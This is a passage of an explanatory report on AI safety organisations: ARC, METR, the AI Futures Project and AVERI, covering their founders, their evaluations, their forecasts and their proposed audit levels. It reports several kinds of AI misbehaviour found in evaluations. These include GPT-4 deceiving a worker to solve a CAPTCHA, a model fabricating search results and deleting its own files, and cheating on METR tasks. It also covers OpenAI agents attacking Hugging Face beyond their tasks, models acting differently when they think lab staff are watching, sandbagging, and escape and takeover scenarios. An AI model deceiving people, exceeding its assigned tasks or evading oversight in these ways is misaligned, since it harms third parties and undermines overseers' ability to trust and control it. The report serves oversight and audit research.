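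ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights, which are easier to analyze mathematically. It also proposed the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that if running a network many times can estimate some quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. A proof would give researchers a clearer standard for understanding a network, under which an explanation of its behavior would have to predict that behavior at least as well as running the network does.

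The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applies the idea to multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Its algorithms estimate properties of the network's behavior directly from the weights, and they improved on sampling. ARC also used them to train one network to imitate another. This did not beat ordinary training, but ARC presented it as a proof of concept.

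ARC hopes that similar calculations on a frontier model could catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, before anyone uses the model. That is still a long way off, because a network with random weights has learned nothing, and most of what makes a frontier model hard to understand comes from what it has learned.

ARC remains small, listing five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, and one person in operations. But Christiano expected it to grow quickly after his return. ARC's board consists of Christiano, Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

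### The evaluations team inside ARC

At DeepMind, Barnes worked with the chief scientist on using scaling laws to forecast AI progress, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. At OpenAI, she helped develop safety targets and tested code-writing models for signs of misalignment before their release. She had therefore already done METR's main work, testing models for danger, inside a company.

NIST credits Christiano with launching the evaluation work now done at METR, while METR calls Barnes its founder. Both can be true because Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which housed the evaluation team, and Barnes led the team and later made it an independent organization.

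Barnes explained the plan in early 2023 at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) argued that a company might build a catastrophically dangerous AI because it wrongly thought the system was safe, or because it expected a rival to build something dangerous anyway. Good tests could reveal the mistake in the first case. In the second, they could give companies something specific to agree on, such as adding a safeguard once a model passed a certain test. She hoped that a few friendly labs would sign up first and that governments would then make the standard mandatory. She thought this might, at best, gain about a year when models were already very capable.

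The team began by asking whether a model could copy itself to new computers, get money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. The researchers connected the model to a program that let it run commands on a server, reason in writing, and start new copies of itself to handle parts of a task. They then asked it to attempt steps that an escape would require, such as running a scam or renting a server. When a step would have meant breaking the law or deceiving a real person, a researcher made up the response.

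In one test they asked text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models, to improve the program it was running in. One copy sensibly delegated part of the job to another. The second copy searched the code, found nothing, and wrote a summary of matches that did not exist. The model also repeatedly deleted all the files on its own server. Barnes concluded that it was far from able to escape, but that it was no longer silly to ask whether a model could.

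She acknowledged that the tests were expensive and partly subjective, since people had to play roles and sometimes judge whether the model had succeeded. The cost concerned her less, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford a few percent more to check it. The subjectivity was a harder problem, because a standard is of little use if the result depends on the evaluator's opinion of the lab.

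The team also risked showing others how to make models more dangerous. Barnes said that by default it would not publish the techniques it discovered, and that it planned an oversight board of people less invested in the project. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

According to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4, OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of the model but did not let it fine-tune them (train them further for the task). ARC found these versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. In the best-known episode, GPT-4, with a researcher's help, got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) gives more detail on both sets of tests.

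The lack of fine-tuning seriously limited the tests. In her talk, Barnes had counted on fine-tuning to bring out abilities that a model might otherwise not show, or might even hide. The result was reassuring about the versions ARC tested, using the methods available to it, but could not establish what a determined user might get out of the released model.

### From ARC Evals to METR

The team, called ARC Evals, separated from ARC in late 2023. According to METR, the team announced on September 19 that it would leave and changed its name to METR on December 4. In the December notice, it said it was finishing its "incubation period" and becoming a standalone nonprofit. METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation, which is consistent with a start inside ARC in 2022.

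ARC was already a nonprofit that could take donations and employ people, so Barnes could start testing models without first setting up an organization. Christiano's reputation probably mattered more, because OpenAI was being asked to show an unreleased model to outsiders, and ARC's founder had run one of OpenAI's own teams. OpenAI named ARC as the evaluator in the system card. By the time Barnes's team left ARC, it had its own record of testing models from two labs.

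The phrase "incubation period" suggests that ARC and Barnes had expected a separation for some time. The split made practical sense, because ARC needed a few mathematicians and a lot of time, while the evaluations team needed engineers, computing infrastructure, security for confidential models and a working relationship with every major lab. The evaluations team was also starting to advise on rules for the industry. A week after announcing the split, it published the basic components of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. The split also let donors support only one of the two programs.

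Barnes later wrote that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that its top priority was to develop the science. METR was a third-party evaluator, but it tested models on terms the companies had agreed to, and in 2023 there was no accepted standard to audit them against. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the team said it was still working out when a model would be too dangerous to release. Its provisional view was that models smaller than GPT-4 were not a concern, and that evaluators should check closely once a model was significantly more capable.

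### The time horizon

METR is best known for a chart showing the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take an expert two hours, not to how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

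To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is considerably shorter.

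In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. These are some of the results, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| Model | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

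Since 2019, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Progress has clearly been fast, but the exact rate depends on the tasks, and the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, not 131. The figures for long tasks are also less certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

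METR's test can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, down from about 14.5 before METR corrected an error. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has not added a model to the series since. Cheating makes the results even less reliable. METR judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert.

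Even an accurate time horizon would not measure how much of a job AI can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and the people it times have about as much context on the project as a new hire. Most jobs involve colleagues, background knowledge and goals that are harder to score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

METR has therefore turned to broader evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it combined benchmarks with open-ended challenges, reports of misbehavior and confidential information from four companies. It concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.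 Three years earlier, Barnes had studied a similar question with text-davinci-003, which could not reliably avoid deleting its own files.

By November 2026, METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. Barnes became head of research in April 2024, when Emma Abele became executive director, and is now chief executive.

### What the founders took with them

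Christiano's choice of problem was influenced mainly by people he knew before he joined OpenAI. He was affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at least three years before he worked at OpenAI, which connected him to people who already worried about advanced AI. He described leaving OpenAI to work on theory as a return to work he had set aside. Open Philanthropy, which he had long advised, gave ARC an early grant. He might well have come to run something like ARC even if he had never joined a lab.

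Christiano gained experience training real models at OpenAI, which made him a more credible critic of the methods used on them. His colleagues there included Hilton, who went on to lead ARC's research, and Barnes, who went on to found METR. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

Hilton looks more like a founder's colleague from industry. His MATS biography lists pure mathematics, OpenAI and then ARC, with no EA organization before OpenAI. The biography is short, so the omission is weak evidence that he had no such tie, but nothing in his known career resembles Christiano's years at 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy.

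Barnes's METR biography likewise mentions only DeepMind and OpenAI. She took from them the practice of testing models before release and knowledge of what a lab might agree to. But she built her team inside an organization founded by an effective altruist, and she recruited at EA Global. In her talk there, she said ARC Evals had received few applications, perhaps because people assumed it already had enough good candidates, and urged the audience to apply.

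## The AI Futures Project

Like Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo worked on advanced AI in effective altruist circles before he joined OpenAI. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and now also recommends government policies on AI. The group cites his OpenAI job when it introduces itself to the public, but he is the only one of its seven staff members who lists a post at a frontier lab.

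### From philosophy to forecasting

According to his biography on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and later to OpenAI. AI Impacts is a small research group known for surveying AI researchers about when they expect machines to match human abilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent futures in which advanced AI causes suffering on an enormous scale. It grew out of the effective altruism movement in German-speaking Europe, so his job there counts as a prior tie to the movement.

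Kokotajlo was at the center when he wrote his best-known early forecast, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which the center still lists among its research. *What 2026 looks like* describes the development of AI year by year from 2022. He thought that most stories about the future go wrong because the author starts with an ending and arranges events to reach it, so he tried to make each year follow from the one before. He admitted that some events seemed implausible but said he could think of nothing more likely. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his forecast.

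Kokotajlo's forecast stayed closer to events than he expected. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that models would reason in writing before answering, that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports, and that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes these successes but acknowledges that he also got many things wrong. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in his post *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could mistake the forecast for a somewhat garbled history of the following four years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his praise is not neutral, but anyone can check the forecast against events.

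OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the next year, and Alexander implies that the forecast was one reason. Kokotajlo had the method and a public record before he worked at any lab.

### What OpenAI added

His main forecast, of when AGI would arrive, changed little while he worked at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs the changes in his estimates and in those of Eli Lifland, a colleague who lists no job at an AI lab. The table gives their medians, the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would exist. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

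| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about 41 years closer between 2018 and 2021, before he worked at a lab. It moved only two more years during 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. He may have seen something inside the company that persuaded him, but ChatGPT came out that November and changed many outsiders' minds too. Lifland's median moved 29 years between 2021 and 2025 without a lab job. He attributed a mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner, which is a reason not to treat the two men's forecasts as fully independent.

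Kokotajlo got practice at OpenAI, where forecasting was part of his job. He also gained knowledgeable readers there. In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project thanks five former OpenAI employees for reviewing *AI 2027*: Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Jeffrey Wu. It also thanks William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, so Kokotajlo drew on both networks.

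Kokotajlo had promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond, but it did not appear while he worked at OpenAI because, according to Alexander, he was not free to speculate in public. The group dates the first draft of what became *AI 2027* to January 2024, three months before he resigned. Kokotajlo (2026) told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he left partly to speak more freely about the industry. The nonprofit, which he formed in 2024 as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, let him finish the sequel.

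### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. It concentrates on AI that speeds up the company's own research. By early 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", China has stolen a copy, and each generation of AI is helping to build the next. Superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, follows within the year.

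The story splits into two endings after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working toward goals of its own. In the "race" ending, the company continues development, and the AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to systems it can understand better and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of people, who then hold enormous power.

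Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027, and Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued period by period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first and later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

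The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 people play roles such as the US president, the Chinese leadership and a lab's chief executive. The game begins in April 2027, just after the superhuman coder appears, because the team considers this the last point in its scenario that is close to a robust prediction. Lab researchers and congressional staffers have played it, so the moves are probably better informed than the team's guesses alone would be. But the way people play a president in a game is weak evidence of what a real one would do, and the most dramatic part of the scenario depends heavily on such decisions.

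### Criticism and replies

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The group replied that 2027 was its modal year, the single most likely one, and that its members' medians were later. Because such a forecast has a long tail of later dates, a person can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability after it. When the group published new forecasts in December 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated how far the forecast had moved back. The complaint about the newspapers was fair, but the group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, and many people were always going to read a year in the title as a prediction.

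FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project's timelines research, also disagreed with the group's own forecasters. It had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as they expected. FutureSearch (2025) pointed this out six months after publication, when progress on coding agents seemed slow.

Other critics examined the model behind the dates and found that a graph the team had shared did not match the model's typical output. The graph made the team appear to forecast faster progress than it had, and the team acknowledged the error. By early 2026, METR's 80 percent time horizon had grown slightly faster than the model typically predicted, but only about two-thirds as fast as the graph showed. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median estimate for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

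Inference Magazine's article *AI 2027* recommended the scenario of the same name both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that had grown out of the labs' intellectual world. The project would accept some of that description, since it calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. It thinks a detailed guess is still useful because people can later check who was right, and it offered to pay for good alternative scenarios and for errors that readers found.

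Researchers disagree more deeply about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably set off a feedback loop, in which AIs find better ways to use the same chips and data and so produce still better AIs. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the evidence supports this. In a discussion that Patel (2026) hosted in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of such a loop in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Progress so far cannot settle the disagreement because the loop has yet to start, so *AI 2027* could match events closely until coding is automated and still be badly wrong about the months that follow.

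### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, an interactive model of when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model at first relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when this would happen. One weakness of this method was that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programming team. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that this change and faster growth in the horizons moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved from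 early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, reversing much of the delay they had added since *AI 2027* appeared.

In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes their software engineers. In its simplest version, the uplift after *t* months is

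U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where U₀ is today's uplift and *d* is how many months the part above 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were already working twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives roughly May 2028.

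The starting figure is very uncertain. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. But the date depends on this figure less than one might expect. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the formula gives spring 2030. The doubling time also matters, since 3.5 months instead of five would bring the original date forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought progress was slower than the surveys implied.

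Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three forecasts. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before setting his own uplift estimates.

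In its August forecasts, the group also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. It had not been clear about this before, so the August dates are not strictly comparable with its earlier ones.

### The scenario against events

The table compares some predictions in *AI 2027* with what happened, using the AI Futures Project's own assessments, including *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

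| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| The leading company reaches $18 billion in annualized revenue in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| Other companies trail the leader by 3 to 9 months | The top US companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
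| China's best models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |

In February the group concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75 percent, and using their median would have given 84 percent. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group grades its own predictions, but it publishes the individual grades, so skeptics can redo the calculation with different weights.

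The scenario predicted the order of events well. It had a section on coding automation for early 2026, when coding agents did become very popular. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also credits it with predicting something like the fight over Anthropic's Fable model. It was too optimistic about security. By this stage of the story, OpenBrain can protect itself against organized cybercriminals and disgruntled employees. But in August the group judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against their own AI agents. About a thousand of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that the agents had known this was outside their assigned tasks.

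The boldest predictions are for 2027, so they have not yet been tested. Kokotajlo seems to have shortened his own timelines again. At the end of September, he told the Senate there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the discussion with Erdil, which Patel released on November 27, he called full automation slightly more likely than not in 2027 alone. He may have changed his mind or meant slightly different milestones. The group had not posted a timelines update on its blog since August.

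### *AI 2040* and Plan A

In July 2026 the group published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In "Plan A", one of the scenario's five plans, the United States and China agree to hold back the most dangerous AI development and to check each other's compliance. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers use the decade to learn how to make it safe. The world economy still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. The group calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of.

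A reader commented on the launch post that the plan seems to assume American leaders will, by 2028, see AI much as the safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that they must settle with China. The reader thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty would probably take over the AI companies instead, an outcome missing from the scenario. The objection is serious, and the group claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

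Kokotajlo has since proposed smaller steps that would not need a treaty. He asked the Senate to require AI companies to be much more transparent and to move computing power away from automating research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10 percent as an example of a lower share.

*AI 2040* made the group an advocate as well as a forecaster. Short timelines make its case for a slowdown more urgent, so readers have more reason to check its forecasts than they did in 2025. The group lengthened its timelines that year even though doing so somewhat hurt its publicity, which suggests that advocacy was not influencing its forecasts then.

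### Where the staff came from

This table follows the AI Futures Project's staff page as it stood in early December 2026.

| Person | Role | Earlier posts on the staff page |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director | OpenAI |
| Thomas Larsen | Research lead | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); founder of the Center for AI Policy |
| Eli Lifland | Research lead | Elicit; co-founder of Sage |
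| Romeo Dean | Researcher | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Lauren Mangla | Managing director | Constellation; Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) |
| Nicole Sanna | Chief of staff | Atlas Fellowship; EA Funds; Sentinel Bio |
| Brendan Halstead | Researcher | MATS; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |

EA Funds, which pools donations and gives them to projects that effective altruists recommend, is the only organization in the table that is clearly an effective altruist (EA) one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, began as a team inside Rethink Priorities, an EA research group. The Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented young people, also had close ties to the movement.

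Most of the others share ideas, staff or donors with EA but exist to work on AI. MIRI belongs to the older Berkeley circle around LessWrong. Constellation is a Berkeley center where AI safety researchers from different organizations work, and SPAR, like MATS, trains newcomers to the field. The Center for AI Policy lobbied for AI safety legislation. Sage builds forecasting tools and demonstrations of AI, and Elicit makes an AI research assistant that came out of Ought, the nonprofit whose board Christiano sat on. Sentinel Bio funds work to prevent pandemics, a cause many effective altruists support.

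Of the seven team members, only Sanna lists a job on the page at what is clearly an effective altruism (EA) organization. The count rises to two with Kokotajlo's earlier job at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and to four if the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also counts as an EA organization. Larsen, Lifland and Mangla have only worked at EA-adjacent organizations. The biographies are short, and a job is weak evidence of what someone believes, but nobody on the team seems to have come from outside EA and adjacent organizations. Only Kokotajlo lists a job at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

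This was already true when *AI 2027* came out. At the time, the group had five staff, including Jonas Vollmer, its chief operating officer. Vollmer had co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo had worked, and the Atlas Fellowship, where Sanna had worked. Those connections came from effective altruist circles, not from OpenAI.

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI still gave the group its public identity. The short introduction to its blog names only him, as "a former OpenAI governance researcher", and he began his Senate testimony with his work at the company. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who made a small donation in 2025, wrote on the group's funding page (AI Futures Project, 2025) that Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower could help it win public and political attention. Nanda also thought the team needed someone with substantial experience of policy or lobbying,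 which Kokotajlo had not gained at OpenAI.

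## AVERI and Guidelight, founded to audit and set standards

Kokotajlo asked the Senate to make AI companies disclose more about their work. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI six months after him, thinks disclosure is not enough. Companies have good reasons to keep some important details confidential, and much of the rest means little to non-experts. In 2025 Brundage co-founded AVERI to work out how independent auditors could examine the confidential details and report conclusions that others can rely on. Steven Adler and Page Hedley, also former OpenAI employees, launched Guidelight AI Standards in May 2026. Guidelight writes standards for AI developers and uses public evidence to grade how well companies meet them.

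### Brundage and his colleagues

Brundage decided to focus on AI policy in about 2012. He was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining OpenAI in 2018. The institute was part of the university but shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the fellowship counts as a prior tie, though a looser one than Christiano's role at 80,000 Hours.

In 2020, while he still worked at OpenAI, he and dozens of coauthors proposed third-party audits as one way to make AI development more trustworthy. Part of the appeal was that competing companies might cut fewer corners if each could trust that its rivals were following the same standards. His time at OpenAI seems to have given him a low opinion of voluntary rules. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forces the companies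 to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules."

AVERI launched with seven staff. Brundage's colleagues have more varied backgrounds than Kokotajlo's. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms caused by AI systems. George Balston came from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Patricia Paskov, who has since become director of standards, is also affiliated with the think tank RAND and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov (Trish)*.

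The labs are better represented among AVERI's five advisers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, used to advise OpenAI on policy, and the computer scientist David Duvenaud spent time at Anthropic. Another adviser, Dean Ball, worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, a very different background from the labs or effective altruism. The board consists of Brundage, Max Henderson and Mike McCormick, whose organization, Halcyon Futures, is an AVERI donor.

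On the day it launched, AVERI published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), its main statement of what audits should look like. The paper has 48 authors. Five were at AVERI, four at the Centre for the Governance of AI (which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute) and three at METR. At least four had worked at OpenAI, including Adler. Others came from UL Solutions, which tests consumer products for safety, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance startup. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim, so the number of names is weak evidence of agreement.

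### What a frontier AI audit covers

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" and an assessment of a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The definition counts general-purpose AI as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best.

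They want auditors to look at four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing a system, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- systems behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or user data
- harms that emerge as many people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm

The main difference from most testing today is that the auditor examines the company as well as its models. Suppose an outside team tests a new model and finds that it cannot help much with a serious cyberattack. The team still doesn't know whether a thief could steal the model, whether staff are using a version without safeguards, or whether managers can overrule the people who decide if it is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". Judging this way could miss an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were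 taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations rather than running in a product that customers used.

An audit also goes out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion come with conditions under which it lapses. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily.

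### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much to trust an audit depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit, each adding to the access provided by the level below.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor may see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; an organization chart and written statements from the company | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
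| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; records of computing power, release decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; all training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
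| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; facilities and staff at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests the model but mostly takes the company's word for everything else. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call this an audit, but includes it because it still provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

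At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether they went as described, and checks statistically that the model it examined is the one customers are getting. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Interviews help the auditor learn how the company makes decisions in practice, which may differ from its written policy.

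An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness, but it depends on the company not trying to deceive the auditor. AAL-3 largely removes that dependence. One of its tools is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power to check whether it has trained anything in secret. For instance, a data center with 100,000 chips provides 9 million chip-days over 90 days. If the company's records account for only 8 million, the auditor has to find out how the other million were used, since they might have been enough to train a large undisclosed model.

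AAL-4 is for situations where even a hostile government would have to believe the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Several teams would work independently, inspect buildings without warning and take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Kokotajlo's Plan A would need audits like these.

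Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. As with Barnes's early tests, the companies can afford this, and a shortage of time and skilled people is probably the bigger obstacle. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, but that AAL-3 would not be ready until at least early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027, and then only if serious investment began soon.

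As Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is using them. This could weaken audit results at every level. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to be AI lab employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field does not really know how to solve the problem. An AAL-1 auditor would struggle to notice it. At AAL-2, access to a model's internals gives the auditor a better chance but does not guarantee success.

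### Why AVERI does not want to be an auditor

AVERI does not plan to sell audits or carry them out regularly. "We're a think tank," Brundage told Kahn, and said he was not trying to sign up the Fortune 500 as customers. He expects established accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do most of the auditing. Few people know enough about both AI and auditing, and the companies that need auditing can offer those people a lot of money, so he suggests mixed teams. A team might include an academic and staff from an audit firm, a cybersecurity company and an AI safety nonprofit.

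This separation lets AVERI ask for more than any auditor can currently deliver, as it does with AAL-3 and AAL-4, an advantage that Brundage does not stress. An organization that sells audits has a financial reason to write a standard that its own staff can meet cheaply and its customers will tolerate. The disadvantage is that AVERI may learn more slowly which of its demands are impractical.

Brundage partly modeled AVERI on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit public companies. Congress created the board after Enron's collapse in 2001 discredited the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board can punish bad auditors. Brundage described AVERI's likely role as similar, but with "soft pressure" in place of formal authority, since it can only criticize them. He and his coauthors want governments to back an AI equivalent of the board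 that has the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

AVERI planned a few pilot audits. Brundage wrote that the aim was to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning to show that a new kind of audit can work and leave others to do it on a large scale. In January the pilots had not started, so the case for the higher assurance levels rested more on comparisons with other industries than on experience of auditing AI companies.

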